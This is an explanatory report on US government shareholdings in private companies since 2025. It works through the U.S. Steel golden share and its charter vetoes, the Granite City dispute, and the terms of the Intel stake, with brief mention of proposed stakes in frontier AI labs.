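# US Government Equity Stakes and Golden Shares in Private Companies since 2025, and Whether They Could Extend to Frontier AI Labs

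## What a share gives its owner, and how governments have used shares before

Since June 2025 the United States government has acquired shares, or rights to buy shares, in dozens of private companies, including the chipmaker Intel, the steelmaker U.S. Steel and the rare-earth miner MP Materials. In Columbia Law School's podcast *Beyond Unprecedented* (2026), the law professor Eric Talley recalls that for much of the last century both progressive and conservative administrations avoided such holdings, partly because they feared cronyism and did not want officials choosing winners. Since June 2026 politicians and executives have also discussed public stakes in frontier AI labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

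No federal agency publishes an official list of the holdings, so totals vary with the counting rule. *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) gives two figures for October. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 40, though some of those deals are still unsigned. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 43, including deals by the Development Finance Corporation, the government's development bank. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* excludes that bank because Congress expressly authorized its minority stakes in 2018. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* puts announced investments at $26.7 billion across thirty deals as of July 2026, with the Commerce Department involved in seventeen. *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the stakes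 appear in no budget document.

### Profits, votes and vetoes

When the government "takes a stake" in a company, its rights depend on the shares it gets. A share can carry a claim on the company's profits, a vote at shareholder meetings, and a veto over particular decisions, or just one of these.

Private investors own all 900,000 ordinary shares of a hypothetical company, Harbor Castings, which pays $10 million a year in dividends. If Harbor issued 100,000 new shares to the government, with full rights to dividends but no votes, the government would own a tenth of the company and collect $1 million of those dividends each year. It would also receive $20 million if a buyer paid $200 million for Harbor. But the private investors would still cast every vote when shareholders elect directors.

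Now suppose the 100,000 new shares carry votes but no right to any money. The government then has 100,000 of 1,000,000 votes, and the private investors can outvote it whenever they agree with one another. If they split 480,000 to 420,000, though, the government can give the smaller side a majority by joining it.

Harbor could instead issue the government a single share with no dividend and no ordinary vote, under a rule that the company may not close its foundry without the holder's written approval. Even if all 900,000 private votes favored closure, the foundry would stay open without that approval. This is called a golden share, and the government's right to approve or refuse the closure is a consent right. The government could stop the closure, but the share would give it no power to make Harbor build a second foundry and no say over matters the rule doesn't cover.

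Real deals often mix these rights, and news reports can be unclear about which ones a deal includes. Ruwitch (2025) told NPR listeners that the government would have no voting rights in Intel. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that the government can in fact vote its Intel shares but has agreed to side with the company's board on most matters.

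### The vocabulary of the deals

A company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) creates its classes of shares and sets the powers of each. The voting shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires the chief executive and makes the largest decisions. Someone who can appoint a director therefore has a say in the company's decisions between shareholder meetings, though that director is only one of several on the board.

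Common stock is the ordinary kind of share and normally carries votes and a claim on profits. Preferred stock carries special rights set out in the company's charter, often including a fixed dividend that the company must pay before common shareholders receive anything. Convertible preferred stock lets its owner collect any such dividend while waiting to see whether the company does well, with the option to exchange it for common stock at a set price.

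A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If the government held a five-year warrant on 50,000 Harbor shares at $20 and the price rose to $30, it could pay $1 million for shares worth $1.5 million. If the price stayed at $15, it would let the warrant lapse. The government owns none of the underlying shares until it uses the warrant, so the Cato Institute marks unexercised warrants separately, though it still counts the companies that issued them.

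Two further terms come from the law on foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign acquisitions for national security risks under Section 721 of the Defense Production Act. It can clear a deal, negotiate conditions for it, or refer it to the president, who may prohibit it. The conditions usually go into a national security agreement, a contract the parties accept so that the investment can proceed. Datta's essay *Evaluating a new tool*, from the policy group Employ America, lists the usual conditions: limits on sending technology abroad, storage of data inside the United States, and government screening of board appointments.

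In June 2025 the agreement covering Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel required a golden share. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025), in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, believe this was the first time CFIUS had required an acquirer to grant a perpetual one. They also found nothing to stop CFIUS from demanding another without the president. But CFIUS reviews only foreign investment, so it could not use this power on a company that raises all its money from Americans.

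### Other holds a government has on a company

Shares are only one source of government influence, and for most companies a minor one. A firm must follow regulations no matter who owns it, and an agency can apply one rule to a whole industry. Regulation can also bring in money. CSIS describes an arrangement in which the government lets Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China and takes part of the revenue, without owning shares in either company.

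As a customer, the government can promise to buy a given quantity or guarantee a minimum price, and a supplier that depends on those orders will listen to what the government wants. As a lender, it can write conditions into the loan agreement that last until the borrower repays. Grants don't have to be repaid, but agencies usually attach milestones to them. None of these tools dilutes the existing owners, whereas issuing new shares does. When Harbor issued 100,000 shares to the government, its private investors' stake fell from 100% to 90%.

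The financial case for shares is that they let the government profit when a company it funds succeeds. A $10 million loan to Harbor could be lost entirely if the company failed, but would return at most $10 million plus interest even if the company tripled in value. Datta argues that warrants correct this imbalance by giving the government part of the gains. Shares can also suit a young company with large upfront costs and no revenue to pay interest. Datta finds the case much weaker for a company that can already raise money from private investors. Intel, for example, could sell shares on the open market. Its federal grants were meant to address the higher cost of building chip plants in the United States, and selling shares to the government doesn't reduce that cost.

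In practice, officials combine these tools. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests* reports that half of the sixteen deals tracked by then involved debt as well as equity, and some included purchase agreements. It can then be hard to tell whether a company is giving way to the government as its shareholder, its creditor or its largest customer.

### Golden shares in Britain and Europe

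Golden shares began in the 1980s, when the British government was selling state-owned firms to private investors and wanted to keep foreign or hostile buyers from taking them over afterwards. It kept one "special share" in each firm it considered sensitive. By December 1987 it held such shares in twelve companies, including British Gas, British Telecom, Rolls-Royce and Jaguar, according to *Golden Shares* (1987) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Each company's articles of association, the British counterpart of the charter, set out the share's powers. By 1996 the list had grown to nineteen companies, and Hansard (1996) records each share's nominal value as £1.

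A government can sell all its ordinary shares in a company and still hold a veto through a special share. In December 1985 the British government sold its last 102.5 million ordinary shares in Cable and Wireless, a telecommunications company, at 587 pence each. These were 22.7% of the ordinary shares in issue. Cable & Wireless Communications' *Share capital history* records that the sale raised about £600 million and left the government with only the special share.

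Many of the British shares had a limited life. An internal paper in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, written as ministers prepared to sell the water and electricity industries, compares two-year and five-year terms for shares that would expire automatically, and treats the choice as essentially political. Some shares expired on schedule, and the government redeemed others. By July 2000, the shares in twelve regional electricity companies, ten water companies, BT and Jaguar had all ended (Hansard, 2000). The shares gave ministers wide discretion while they lasted. When asked in 1995 how the government would use them, the minister Sir George Young said it was not possible to define the circumstances in advance (Hansard, 1995).

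Other European governments, including France, Italy and Germany, used similar devices, which were challenged under European Union law. Britain still held fourteen golden shares when officials in Brussels took up the issue. The EU's treaties guarantee the free movement of capital between member states. The European Court of Justice reasoned that investors from other member states will hesitate to buy into a company if a government can overrule its owners, so special state rights restrict that freedom unless the government can justify them. In 2007 the court ruled against the protections that German law gave the state of Lower Saxony in Volkswagen, and in 2010 against Portugal's golden shares in Portugal Telecom. Cooley and colleagues note that European governments used golden shares less after the rulings. The treaties do not bind the United States, so challenges to its new holdings have to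 rest on other law.

### American rescues

American precedents come mostly from emergencies. During the Great Depression, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, put capital into failing banks in return for voting shares. According to Datta, it held voting rights in thousands of companies and used them, limiting executive pay and replacing some officers.

In 1980 Congress agreed to rescue the carmaker Chrysler with government-backed loans, and insisted that the government also receive warrants. Representative William Green defended the warrants by pointing out that a private lender taking the same risk would have demanded a share of the gains. Chrysler repaid the loans seven years early, and the government made about $300 million on the warrants.

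During the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, the government took much larger stakes in General Motors and Chrysler, which were effectively insolvent, and in the insurer AIG, which was close to collapse. It sold the stakes once the danger had passed. A rescue statute that Congress passed in 2008 required the Treasury to take warrants or similar instruments so that taxpayers would share in any recovery. Built In's *Trump Is Using Your Taxes to Boost Chipmaking and Rare Earths* contrasts those temporary stakes with the practice since 2025, in which equity has become a routine condition of federal support.

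Most of the companies in the recent deals were solvent. CSIS calls the new policy "not a bailout but a proactive investment", aimed mainly at reducing dependence on Chinese supplies. The Commerce Department now routinely takes equity in companies it funds. In May 2026 it offered research money to quantum-computing companies on the condition that it receive a "minority, non-controlling equity stake" in each, according to NIST, the standards agency within the department. It set the same condition for a group of chip-technology companies in July, according to a second NIST release.

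The government also did not promise to sell its stakes. The U.S. Steel share has no expiry date, unlike many earlier British golden shares. In July 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, likened the stakes to "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund" (a state investment fund), which suggests that the government intends to hold them. Datta proposes that agencies set the terms of their exit before they invest, for instance by requiring that the government's shares be sold first when a company lists on the stock market. The longer officials hold a stake, the more reason they have to protect its value through other policies, including those that affect the company's competitors.

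### Timeline

- June 2025: President Trump allows Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel on condition that the government receives a golden share.
- July and August 2025: The Pentagon announces a purchase of MP Materials stock, and the government agrees to become a shareholder in Intel.
- May 2026: The Commerce Department announces plans to take stakes in a group of quantum-computing companies.
- June and July 2026: Trump says on June 5 that the government may take stakes in AI companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reports. Weeks later comes news that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated public stakes in all the leading AI companies, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.
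- October 22, 2026: The Commerce Department signs letters of intent with four more companies, which brings DeHaven's count to 40.
- Early December 2026: The number of deals is still growing, as Feng (2026), in *Why the US government is increasingly acquiring stakes in private companies*, reported on November 29. No frontier AI lab has announced a government stake.

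## The golden share in U.S. Steel: one share and a list of vetoes

In December 2023, Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel for between $14 billion and $15 billion. The United Steelworkers union and all three 2024 presidential candidates opposed the sale, according to S&P Global (2025).

The companies notified CFIUS in March 2024. The committee sent the case to President Biden that December, and on January 3, 2025 he prohibited the purchase on national security grounds. His order included a standard clause, meant for changed circumstances, that reserved the president's authority to issue further orders. Trump relied on that clause on April 7 when he told CFIUS to review the deal again, and the committee reported back on May 21. Cooley and colleagues describe this as the first time a president had reopened a CFIUS case that an earlier president had closed. They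 add that Trump's order contains the same clause, so a later president could reopen the approval.

Trump allowed the purchase on June 13 with a White House order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation*. The order repeats Biden's finding that the purchase might threaten national security but concludes that conditions could address the threat. The prohibition stayed in force, except that Nippon may own U.S. Steel if the companies sign a national security agreement close to a draft the government supplied and "remain in compliance thereafter". A breach could therefore bring the prohibition back years after the sale.

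The companies signed the same day and completed the sale on June 18. U.S. Steel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, lists what they promised: about $11 billion of new investment by 2028, a golden share for the government, and commitments on domestic production and trade. A week after the sale, the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025) reported that the companies had not published the agreement. Outsiders know the vetoes mainly from U.S. Steel's charter, which the company filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

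### One share and one director

The government holds a single share of "Class G" preferred stock, which resembles the veto share in the Harbor Castings example. U.S. Steel is now a wholly owned subsidiary of Nippon, which receives the profits, and the Class G share has no economic value. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in June 2026 that the share gives the United States no financial stake, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*.

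Lawyers who spoke to S&P Global disagreed over whether to call the golden share ownership. Antonia Tzinova of the law firm Holland & Knight said the government "literally owns equity, even if it's nominal". David Plotinsky, who once ran the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, understood the share to be a way to appoint a director, with no equity involved. Neither suggested that it would bring in any money.

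The holder of the golden share has the exclusive right to appoint one member of U.S. Steel's board. This is the only power in the package that doesn't depend on the company proposing something. The appointed director can vote even on matters the government can't veto.

### The list of vetoes

Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) reprints Article VI of the charter, which lists the consent rights. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* identifies the document as the company's Fifth Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation. By November 2025 Trump was citing a Sixth Certificate, with the share's powers in Article IV(B). U.S. Steel had evidently restated its charter again, which required the government's consent if the share already existed. The terms below are from the earlier June text.

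| Decision that needs written consent | Last date | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the charter | None | Changes for which the national security agreement provides |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh, or moving its legal home outside the United States | None | None |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying a promised investment | None | The promise depends on the company getting permits quickly |
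| Closing, idling or selling Granite City Works in Illinois | June 18, 2027 | "Temporary Idling"; events outside the company's control |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | June 18, 2035 | The same |
| Departing from the advice of Treasury and Commerce on trade actions | None | None |
| Making a material acquisition of an American business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers | None | None |
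| Letting average spot prices over six months fall below 85% of a benchmark | None | None |
| Taking direct financial aid from the Japanese government | None | Loans on commercial terms from Japanese state-related lenders; research aid in Japan |
| Cutting employees' base salary | June 18, 2030 | None |
| Making material changes to how the company sources raw materials and steel in the United States | None | Changes intended to benefit the company, its operations or its customers |

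Nearly every item is only a power to refuse, though press accounts sometimes make this unclear. S&P Global's report, for example, lists closing plants and moving the headquarters among the government's rights, but the charter only lets the government refuse those steps.

The trade item comes closest to an instruction, because the charter requires U.S. Steel to follow the recommendation of the Treasury and Commerce departments on trade cases unless it obtains consent to do otherwise. American steelmakers regularly ask the government for duties on imported steel, and a company with a Japanese owner might prefer to stay out of a case against Japanese exports.

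S&P Global put the price of hot-rolled coil, a basic sheet steel, at $865 a short ton on June 25, 2025. If the benchmark had averaged that much over six months, the price floor would have barred U.S. Steel from averaging less than about $735 on its own spot sales without consent. The floor is probably meant to stop Nippon from using U.S. Steel to undercut American rivals, but it may seldom matter in practice. Spot sales made up 24% of the company's flat-rolled sales in 2024 and 44% of sales from its mini mills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. Ali Oktay, an analyst at S&P Global, pointed out that the company sells much of the rest at fixed prices, and that its market-based sales already follow published indices. The clause sets no maximum price, so it doesn't protect U.S. Steel's customers from high prices.

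Some of the vetoes are narrower than press descriptions suggest. The pay clause covers only cuts to base salary and ends in 2030, though Techdirt describes it as a veto over executive pay. The board can raise executives' salaries or cut their bonuses without the government's approval. The sourcing clause has an exception so broad that the company's lawyers could fit most changes into it.

Article VI has no separate item on moving production or jobs out of the country, although the companies announced that this would need consent and Lutnick said the same on social media, as Fortune (2025) reported. The ban on closing and idling plants covers the most drastic cases, but U.S. Steel could keep every plant open and still shift part of its output abroad. A veto over that would have to come from elsewhere in the charter or from the unpublished agreement.

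The share has no expiry date, and Nippon will still need permission to rename U.S. Steel after June 2035. But the protections that matter most to steelworkers will have expired by then, so Nippon could close every U.S. Steel plant in the country without breaching Article VI.

### Acts without consent are void

Breaking an ordinary contract gives the injured side a legal claim, but under U.S. Steel's charter, a listed act without written consent is "null and void ab initio" (it never had legal effect) and "ultra vires" (the company had no power to do it). If U.S. Steel sold a Pennsylvania mill in 2030 without consent, the buyer would not own the mill. Few buyers or lenders would take that risk, so the rule should deter such a sale even if no official is paying attention. The ban also covers acts carried out "indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise", so U.S. Steel can't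 escape the list by merging into another company with a different charter.

The rule works less well against decisions that involve no buyer or lender. If the company shut down a furnace without consent, the decision would be void, but the government would still have to persuade a court to order U.S. Steel to restart the furnace. The dispute at Granite City in September 2025 concerned a decision of this kind, and it never reached a court.

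### Who gives the consent

Article VI names Donald J. Trump and requires consent from him or his designee while he is serving as president. At any other time, consent must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments, which monitor the agreement. The White House told the Associated Press that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is". The charter's text doesn't support that, since the consent rights go to the two departments if another president takes office.

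Techdirt calls this the "personal capture" of a company by a politician, and The Deep Dive says it isn't a government golden share in the usual sense. The power does end when Trump leaves office, though. Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who used to work on CFIUS cases in government, called the president's direct involvement unique. But he told S&P Global that one could argue it makes little difference, since the CFIUS agencies answer to the president anyway. That argument is persuasive about who has the final say. The wording has more effect on how decisions get made, since for now Trump or his delegate can grant or refuse consent without two departments first having to agree.

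The charter also limits whom Trump may choose. It bars anyone affiliated with Ancora Holdings, an investment firm that owned U.S. Steel shares and campaigned in February 2025 to replace the company's chief executive and leadership team. S&P Global found three people on the list of disqualified individuals: Ancora's chief executive Fred DiSanto; James Chadwick, who heads one of its subsidiaries; and Alan Kestenbaum, the former steel executive whom Ancora had proposed to lead U.S. Steel. The clause has no obvious connection to national security, but it prevents management's recent opponents from exercising the president's veto.

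Trump (2025) filled both positions in a letter to the company's general counsel dated November 20. He made William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, his designee for consent decisions. He gave the board seat to David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, an office that helps companies with large investments in the United States. Both appointments last as long as the men work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. The companies had announced that the government would appoint an "independent" director. Shapiro may be independent of Nippon, but he and Kimmitt, who now holds the veto, both work for the Commerce Department.

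In the letter, Trump describes the share as a way to oversee U.S. Steel's activities and "ensure the company continues operating" its American plants. Article VI gives him less power than that, letting him block a closure only before a certain date, with exceptions.

### Granite City: was the plant going idle?

The blast furnaces at Granite City Works, in Illinois near St. Louis, had been idle since late 2023, before Nippon bought U.S. Steel, and the remaining workers processed slabs of steel made elsewhere. In September 2025 the company announced in a letter that it would stop processing slabs there too. According to the trade magazine Recycling Today, about 800 workers would keep their jobs until at least 2027 because of the national security agreement. U.S. Steel therefore planned to keep paying them while the plant produced little or nothing.

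U.S. Steel reversed course within weeks, after Lutnick told its chief executive, David Burritt, that Trump would use the golden share to stop the plan. On September 19 the company announced that it would keep sending slabs to Granite City. In a statement quoted by The Japan Times (2025), it said that its goal had been to "maintain flexibility" and that it was pleased to have found a solution.

*Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) presented this as a use of the share, as did many other reports. A White House statement quoted by the trade newspaper Transport Topics said, more exactly, that the administration had blocked the idling "with the threat" of the president's power. No one has published a request for consent or a written refusal. Trump named Kimmitt as his designee two months later.

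If U.S. Steel had not backed down, the dispute would have depended on what "idle" means. The company could have said that the plant was not closing, since 800 people would remain on the payroll. It could also have argued that stopping one part of the works does not idle the whole, since the blast furnaces were already cold when the charter took effect and no one had called that a breach.

The government had the better reading of the main clause. Article VI protects production sites from being idled and deals with pay in a separate item. Paying workers doesn't keep a plant in production, and with the furnaces cold, slab processing was most of what Granite City still did. The exception for "Temporary Idling" is harder for the government to answer. The capitalization indicates that the term has its own definition, and U.S. Steel, which wanted flexibility, may have meant to restart when demand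 recovered. If the pause had met that definition, the company would not have needed the president's consent.

The reversal settled none of this. Nippon had spent a year and a half getting the deal approved, and its ownership of U.S. Steel depended on keeping to the agreement. It had little reason to fight the president over one mill three months after the sale. Giving way was also fairly cheap, since the company had planned to pay the workers anyway. The additional cost was shipping and processing slabs it would have preferred to use elsewhere, and the government bore none of that cost.

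On December 4, 2025, U.S. Steel (2025) announced that it was restarting one of Granite City's two blast furnaces. Burritt attributed the decision to several months of studying customer demand. Politics may also have played a part, since the restart came eleven weeks after the White House intervened, but Article VI does not allow the government to order a furnace restarted. If demand was recovering that autumn, the slab stoppage might have proved temporary anyway.

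### The share in 2026

No formal veto has become public in 2026 either. At a June event in Braddock, Pennsylvania, marking the sale's anniversary, a local television station asked Lutnick whether the government had used the share in its first year. The share's most visible effect that year was on a negotiation that the government was not part of.

U.S. Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs began talks with the United Steelworkers in July over new contracts. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg Law article, covered the talks as an early test of what the share does for workers. The union had opposed both the sale and the golden share. But Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, thought the share now helped the union, which started the talks with some job protections it would normally have had to bargain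 for. The union could also use those protections as leverage against Cleveland-Cliffs, because when one of the two steelmakers settles, the other usually accepts similar terms to avoid being the only one with a strike.

The vetoes also made U.S. Steel more cautious, because a company that needs permission to cut investment or idle a plant has fewer ways to save money in a downturn. Labor experts expected U.S. Steel to be slower to promise higher wages and health benefits. Velazquez called the share a "wild card" for the union because its value depends on whether the president wants to use it on workers' behalf.

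The union's chief complaint about the sale was that Nippon would move work to non-union plants inside the United States. The golden share does not prevent this as long as the unionized plants keep running, so the union had to bargain over it itself. The tentative contract it reached on November 19 covers more than 10,000 workers at 13 facilities and includes $4.5 billion of investment at union-represented sites, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). Granite City's protection under Article VI ends seven months after the tentative agreement.

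### Ordinary mitigation or near-nationalization?

Several lawyers who handle CFIUS cases found much of the U.S. Steel list familiar. Plotinsky told S&P Global that the deal was unique, "although probably not as much so as people think". About a fifth of the distinct notices filed with CFIUS were approved with conditions, according to a client memo from the law firm Cravath. The committee's 2023 report to Congress describes conditions that keep operations in the United States, restrict hiring, guarantee supplies to the government, and put a government-approved director on the board.

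Cooley and colleagues are much more alarmed. They think the deal sets a precedent that would let CFIUS "effectively nationalize" any American business with a conceivable link to national or economic security. They worry especially about buyers from allied countries, who would have to factor in a permanent government veto before making an offer. They note, however, that the government's powers cover only U.S. Steel, not Nippon's operations in other countries.

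"Nationalization" is too strong a word for the government's rights. A government that nationalizes a company takes over its ownership or its management. Here Nippon collects the profits and runs the business, and the government has one director and a list of decisions it can block. But "ordinary mitigation" doesn't fit well either. Plotinsky himself knew of no earlier case in which a company had issued stock to the government, or in which CFIUS had demanded capital spending. The price floor and the protection of base pay are also unusual, and look more like industrial and labor policy than security measures.

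The more the military needs U.S. Steel, the more of these vetoes national security can justify. Scott Lincicome, a trade specialist quoted by Techdirt, wrote that the armed forces use only a tiny amount of domestic steel and buy none of it from this company. If he is right, the clauses on wages, prices and the company's name seem to have little to do with defense. Joshua Gruenspecht of the law firm Wilson Sonsini was milder, telling the trade magazine Walls & Ceilings that a golden share makes it harder to separate security analysis from political decisions.

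The Granite City episode is stronger evidence for the critics than the charter is. A cabinet secretary overruled the owner on whether one mill should keep processing steel, and he did it through a message to the chief executive, without a formal decision that anyone could have challenged. Still, the charter covers that subject. When Nippon bought the company, it accepted a restriction on idling the plant and knew when the restriction would end.

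## The Intel stake: a large holding with few formal rights

The government agreed to take up to 433.3 million shares in Intel ten weeks after it took a single U.S. Steel share with no economic value. The Intel shares are worth billions of dollars but come with no vetoes, so Intel can close a plant, move its headquarters or replace its chief executive without the government's approval.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, signed the agreement on August 22, 2025, and President Trump also signed it. Intel attached the full text to its *Form 8-K* of August 25, 2025, so outsiders can check its terms, unlike those of U.S. Steel's unpublished national security agreement. Intel's press release describes the holding as "passive ownership", with no board seat and no governance or information rights. Passive here means that the owner has given up board seats and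 most of its freedom to vote as it chooses.

### Turning grants into shares

In November 2024 the Commerce Department signed a funding agreement with Intel under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip manufacturing in the United States. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion in grants and was still due about $5.7 billion. It was also due $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a CHIPS Act program that supplies trusted chips to the Defense Department. Under the August agreement, Intel gave the government shares in exchange for both unpaid sums.

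| Money for Intel | Amount | Shares for Commerce | Price per share | Delivery of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining CHIPS Act grants, paid early | $5.695 billion | 274,583,000 | $20.74 | At closing, on August 27, 2025 |
| Secure Enclave payments | $3.1748 billion | 158,740,000 | $20.00 | From escrow, as Intel receives the money |
| Total | $8.8698 billion | 433,323,000 | $20.47 | |

Intel described the total as a 9.9% stake, dividing the new shares by the 4,377 million that existed before the deal. The government's portion is 9.0% if the new shares are also counted among Intel's outstanding shares. The parties seem to have settled on the percentage first and worked back to a number of shares. If every share had been priced at $20, the same money would have bought about 443 million shares, or 10.1% by Intel's method.

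In return, Intel got its money sooner and with fewer conditions. Under the 2024 agreement, Commerce released grants as Intel met project milestones. Commerce was entitled to part of the cash flow from any project that did better than a set threshold, and it imposed workforce policies. Intel's *Form 8-K* of August 29, 2025 reports that an amendment removed the milestones, the cash-flow sharing and any workforce policies that the law did not require. Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs. The government also gave up its rights to reclaim the earlier $2.2 billion or share in profits linked to it.

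Some limits from the CHIPS Act remain. Intel may not spend the awards on dividends, share buybacks or facilities abroad. The law also restricts Intel's expansion of chip production in certain foreign countries, its joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities, and the sale of control of the company to prohibited buyers. If Intel breaches these limits, Commerce may be able to demand some or all of the money back.

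The deal therefore made Commerce a major shareholder while weakening its influence over Intel's construction projects. An agency that pays by milestone can withhold the next payment when a plant falls behind schedule. Commerce paid the whole $5.695 billion at closing, and the share agreement does not require Intel to finish any plant by a given date.

### Shares in escrow

Intel itself holds the Secure Enclave shares in escrow for Commerce and releases one share for each $20 it receives of the corresponding funds. Until a share is released, Commerce can't vote it, sell it or receive any payments on it. Commerce could therefore vote only about 5.9% of Intel's shares at closing.

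Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended in June records the release of about 13 million escrowed shares in the first half of the year. With the shares it received at closing, Commerce has at least 287 million, or about 5.7% of the 5,044 million outstanding in July. Any shares released in late 2025 would add to that total. Even if the whole escrow is eventually released, the stake will be only a little over 8%, because Intel has issued other shares since the deal.

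When the period for Secure Enclave payments ends, Commerce gets half of the shares still in escrow without paying for them, and Intel cancels the other half. This applies regardless of why any payments weren't made. If Intel had never received any Secure Enclave money, Commerce would have gotten 79.37 million shares this way and Intel would have canceled the same number. The government would then have held about 354 million shares for its $5.695 billion, an average of $16.09 each.

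This rule gives the government a financial reason to withhold payment when Intel trades below $40, because withholding $20 loses it only half a share. Above $40, paying is the better deal. Intel traded well below $40 when the parties signed, but by November 2026 its price was about $56. Officials are unlikely to act on this arithmetic alone, since the government wants the chips that Secure Enclave pays for and the program has its own payment terms. Still, Intel agreed that it could lose both the money and the shares, even if the missed payments were not its fault.

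The escrow has also distorted Intel's accounts. Intel has promised to hand over these shares at $20 each, so the promise becomes more expensive whenever the market price rises. Intel recorded a non-cash loss of $13.6 billion on the escrowed shares in the first half of 2026, which made up most of its $14.8 billion net loss. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $1.8 billion but reported a net loss of $11 billion.

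### The foundry warrant

Commerce also received a warrant to buy 240,516,150 more shares, about 5% of the company, at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for Intel and other companies. Reorganizing the foundry within Intel's corporate group doesn't trigger the warrant. The warrant expires five years after closing, in August 2030.

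If Commerce exercised the warrant, Intel would owe it the difference between the average market price over 15 trading days and $20 for each share. Commerce would not pay the $20, and Intel could choose to settle in cash or shares. At the November 6, 2026 closing price of $56.28, the difference is $36.28 a share. Intel would owe about 155 million new shares or about $8.7 billion in cash, which is almost as much as the government agreed to pay for its entire stake.

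So a buyer of the foundry would have to offer enough to make up for that cost, or Intel's shareholders would be worse off. The warrant makes a sale expensive but doesn't forbid it, whereas a sale of a protected U.S. Steel plant without consent would be void. Intel could also sell 49% of the foundry without triggering the warrant.

The deterrent is weakest when Intel is in trouble, which is also when shareholders would be most likely to demand a sale. If Intel's shares fell below $20, the warrant would be worth nothing, and selling the foundry would cost Intel nothing extra. At Intel's record price in June 2026, the same warrant would have cost the company about $29 billion.

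### When the government can sell

Commerce could not transfer any of its shares for the first year. That restriction ended on August 27, 2026, two months after Intel's share price peaked. Commerce may now sell the shares it has received, but only through government auctions or broadly syndicated offerings, in which a group of banks sells to many investors, so it cannot sell the whole block privately to one of Intel's rivals. It may also borrow against the shares, and Intel must help with the paperwork.

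Intel has to help with a sale through underwriters only if the sale includes at least 15% of all the shares in the deal, counting those under the warrant. That comes to about 101 million shares, or $5.7 billion at the November price. Intel need not support more than two such sales in any 12 months. Its board can postpone one for up to 45 days at a time, and up to 90 days a year, if it believes the timing would seriously harm the company.

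Intel registered the shares for resale soon after closing, as the agreement required. Intel's *Form 8-K* of September 5, 2025 notes that registering shares is not the same as selling them. Intel would receive none of the proceeds if the government sold. There appear to be no reports of a sale since the bar ended, and *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026) still treated the full stake as the government's on November 8.

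The transfer rules would also complicate putting the Intel shares into a sovereign wealth fund, as Kevin Hassett suggested doing with the government's stakes. Moving the shares to a separate fund isn't a broadly syndicated offering, so Commerce would probably need Intel's agreement or a new law.

### How Commerce must vote

The government can vote its Intel shares, although some news reports said it could not. The mistake probably comes from the press release, which rules out "governance" rights but says in the next sentence that the government will vote with the board. Section 4.6 of the agreement requires Commerce to have its shares counted toward the quorum at meetings, vote for every nominee and proposal the board recommends, and vote against everything else. Commerce also may not join a campaign to act by written consent, without a meeting, unless the board recommends it.

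This adds at least 287 million votes to the board's side in nearly every contest.

Commerce may vote as it wishes on three kinds of proposal:

- those about Intel doing something that would violate the agreement or the warrant
- those that seek to end Intel's relationship with the federal government, or would seriously harm that relationship
- those that would seriously damage Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrant

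Commerce also never has to vote in a way that conflicts with applicable law, and the agreement defines "Laws" very broadly. The definition includes guidelines, administrative orders and even requests from a government authority, "whether or not having the force of law". Read literally, a letter from another department asking Commerce to vote against Intel's directors might release it from its promise. A court would probably resist a reading that let the government cancel its own commitment this way, but the wording gives Commerce an argument that a narrower definition would not.

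### Three votes under Section 4.6

Suppose some investors want to vote down one of the board's nominees in a routine director election. Commerce must support the nominee. If 4 billion shares are voted, including Commerce's 288 million, and a majority decides, those investors need more than 2 billion of the remaining 3.7 billion votes, or about 54%. If Commerce's shares had no votes, they would need only a bare majority of the others.

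If an investment fund nominated its own directors to push Intel to sell the foundry, Commerce would have to vote against them, even if the administration had come to favor a sale. The exception for proposals that harm Intel's relationship with the government would probably not apply, because the warrant has terms that cover a sale and the fund wouldn't be trying to end Intel's government work. The exception might apply if the candidates also promised to tear up the agreement with Commerce, but this would make no practical difference, because it would only allow Commerce to oppose candidates it already had to oppose.

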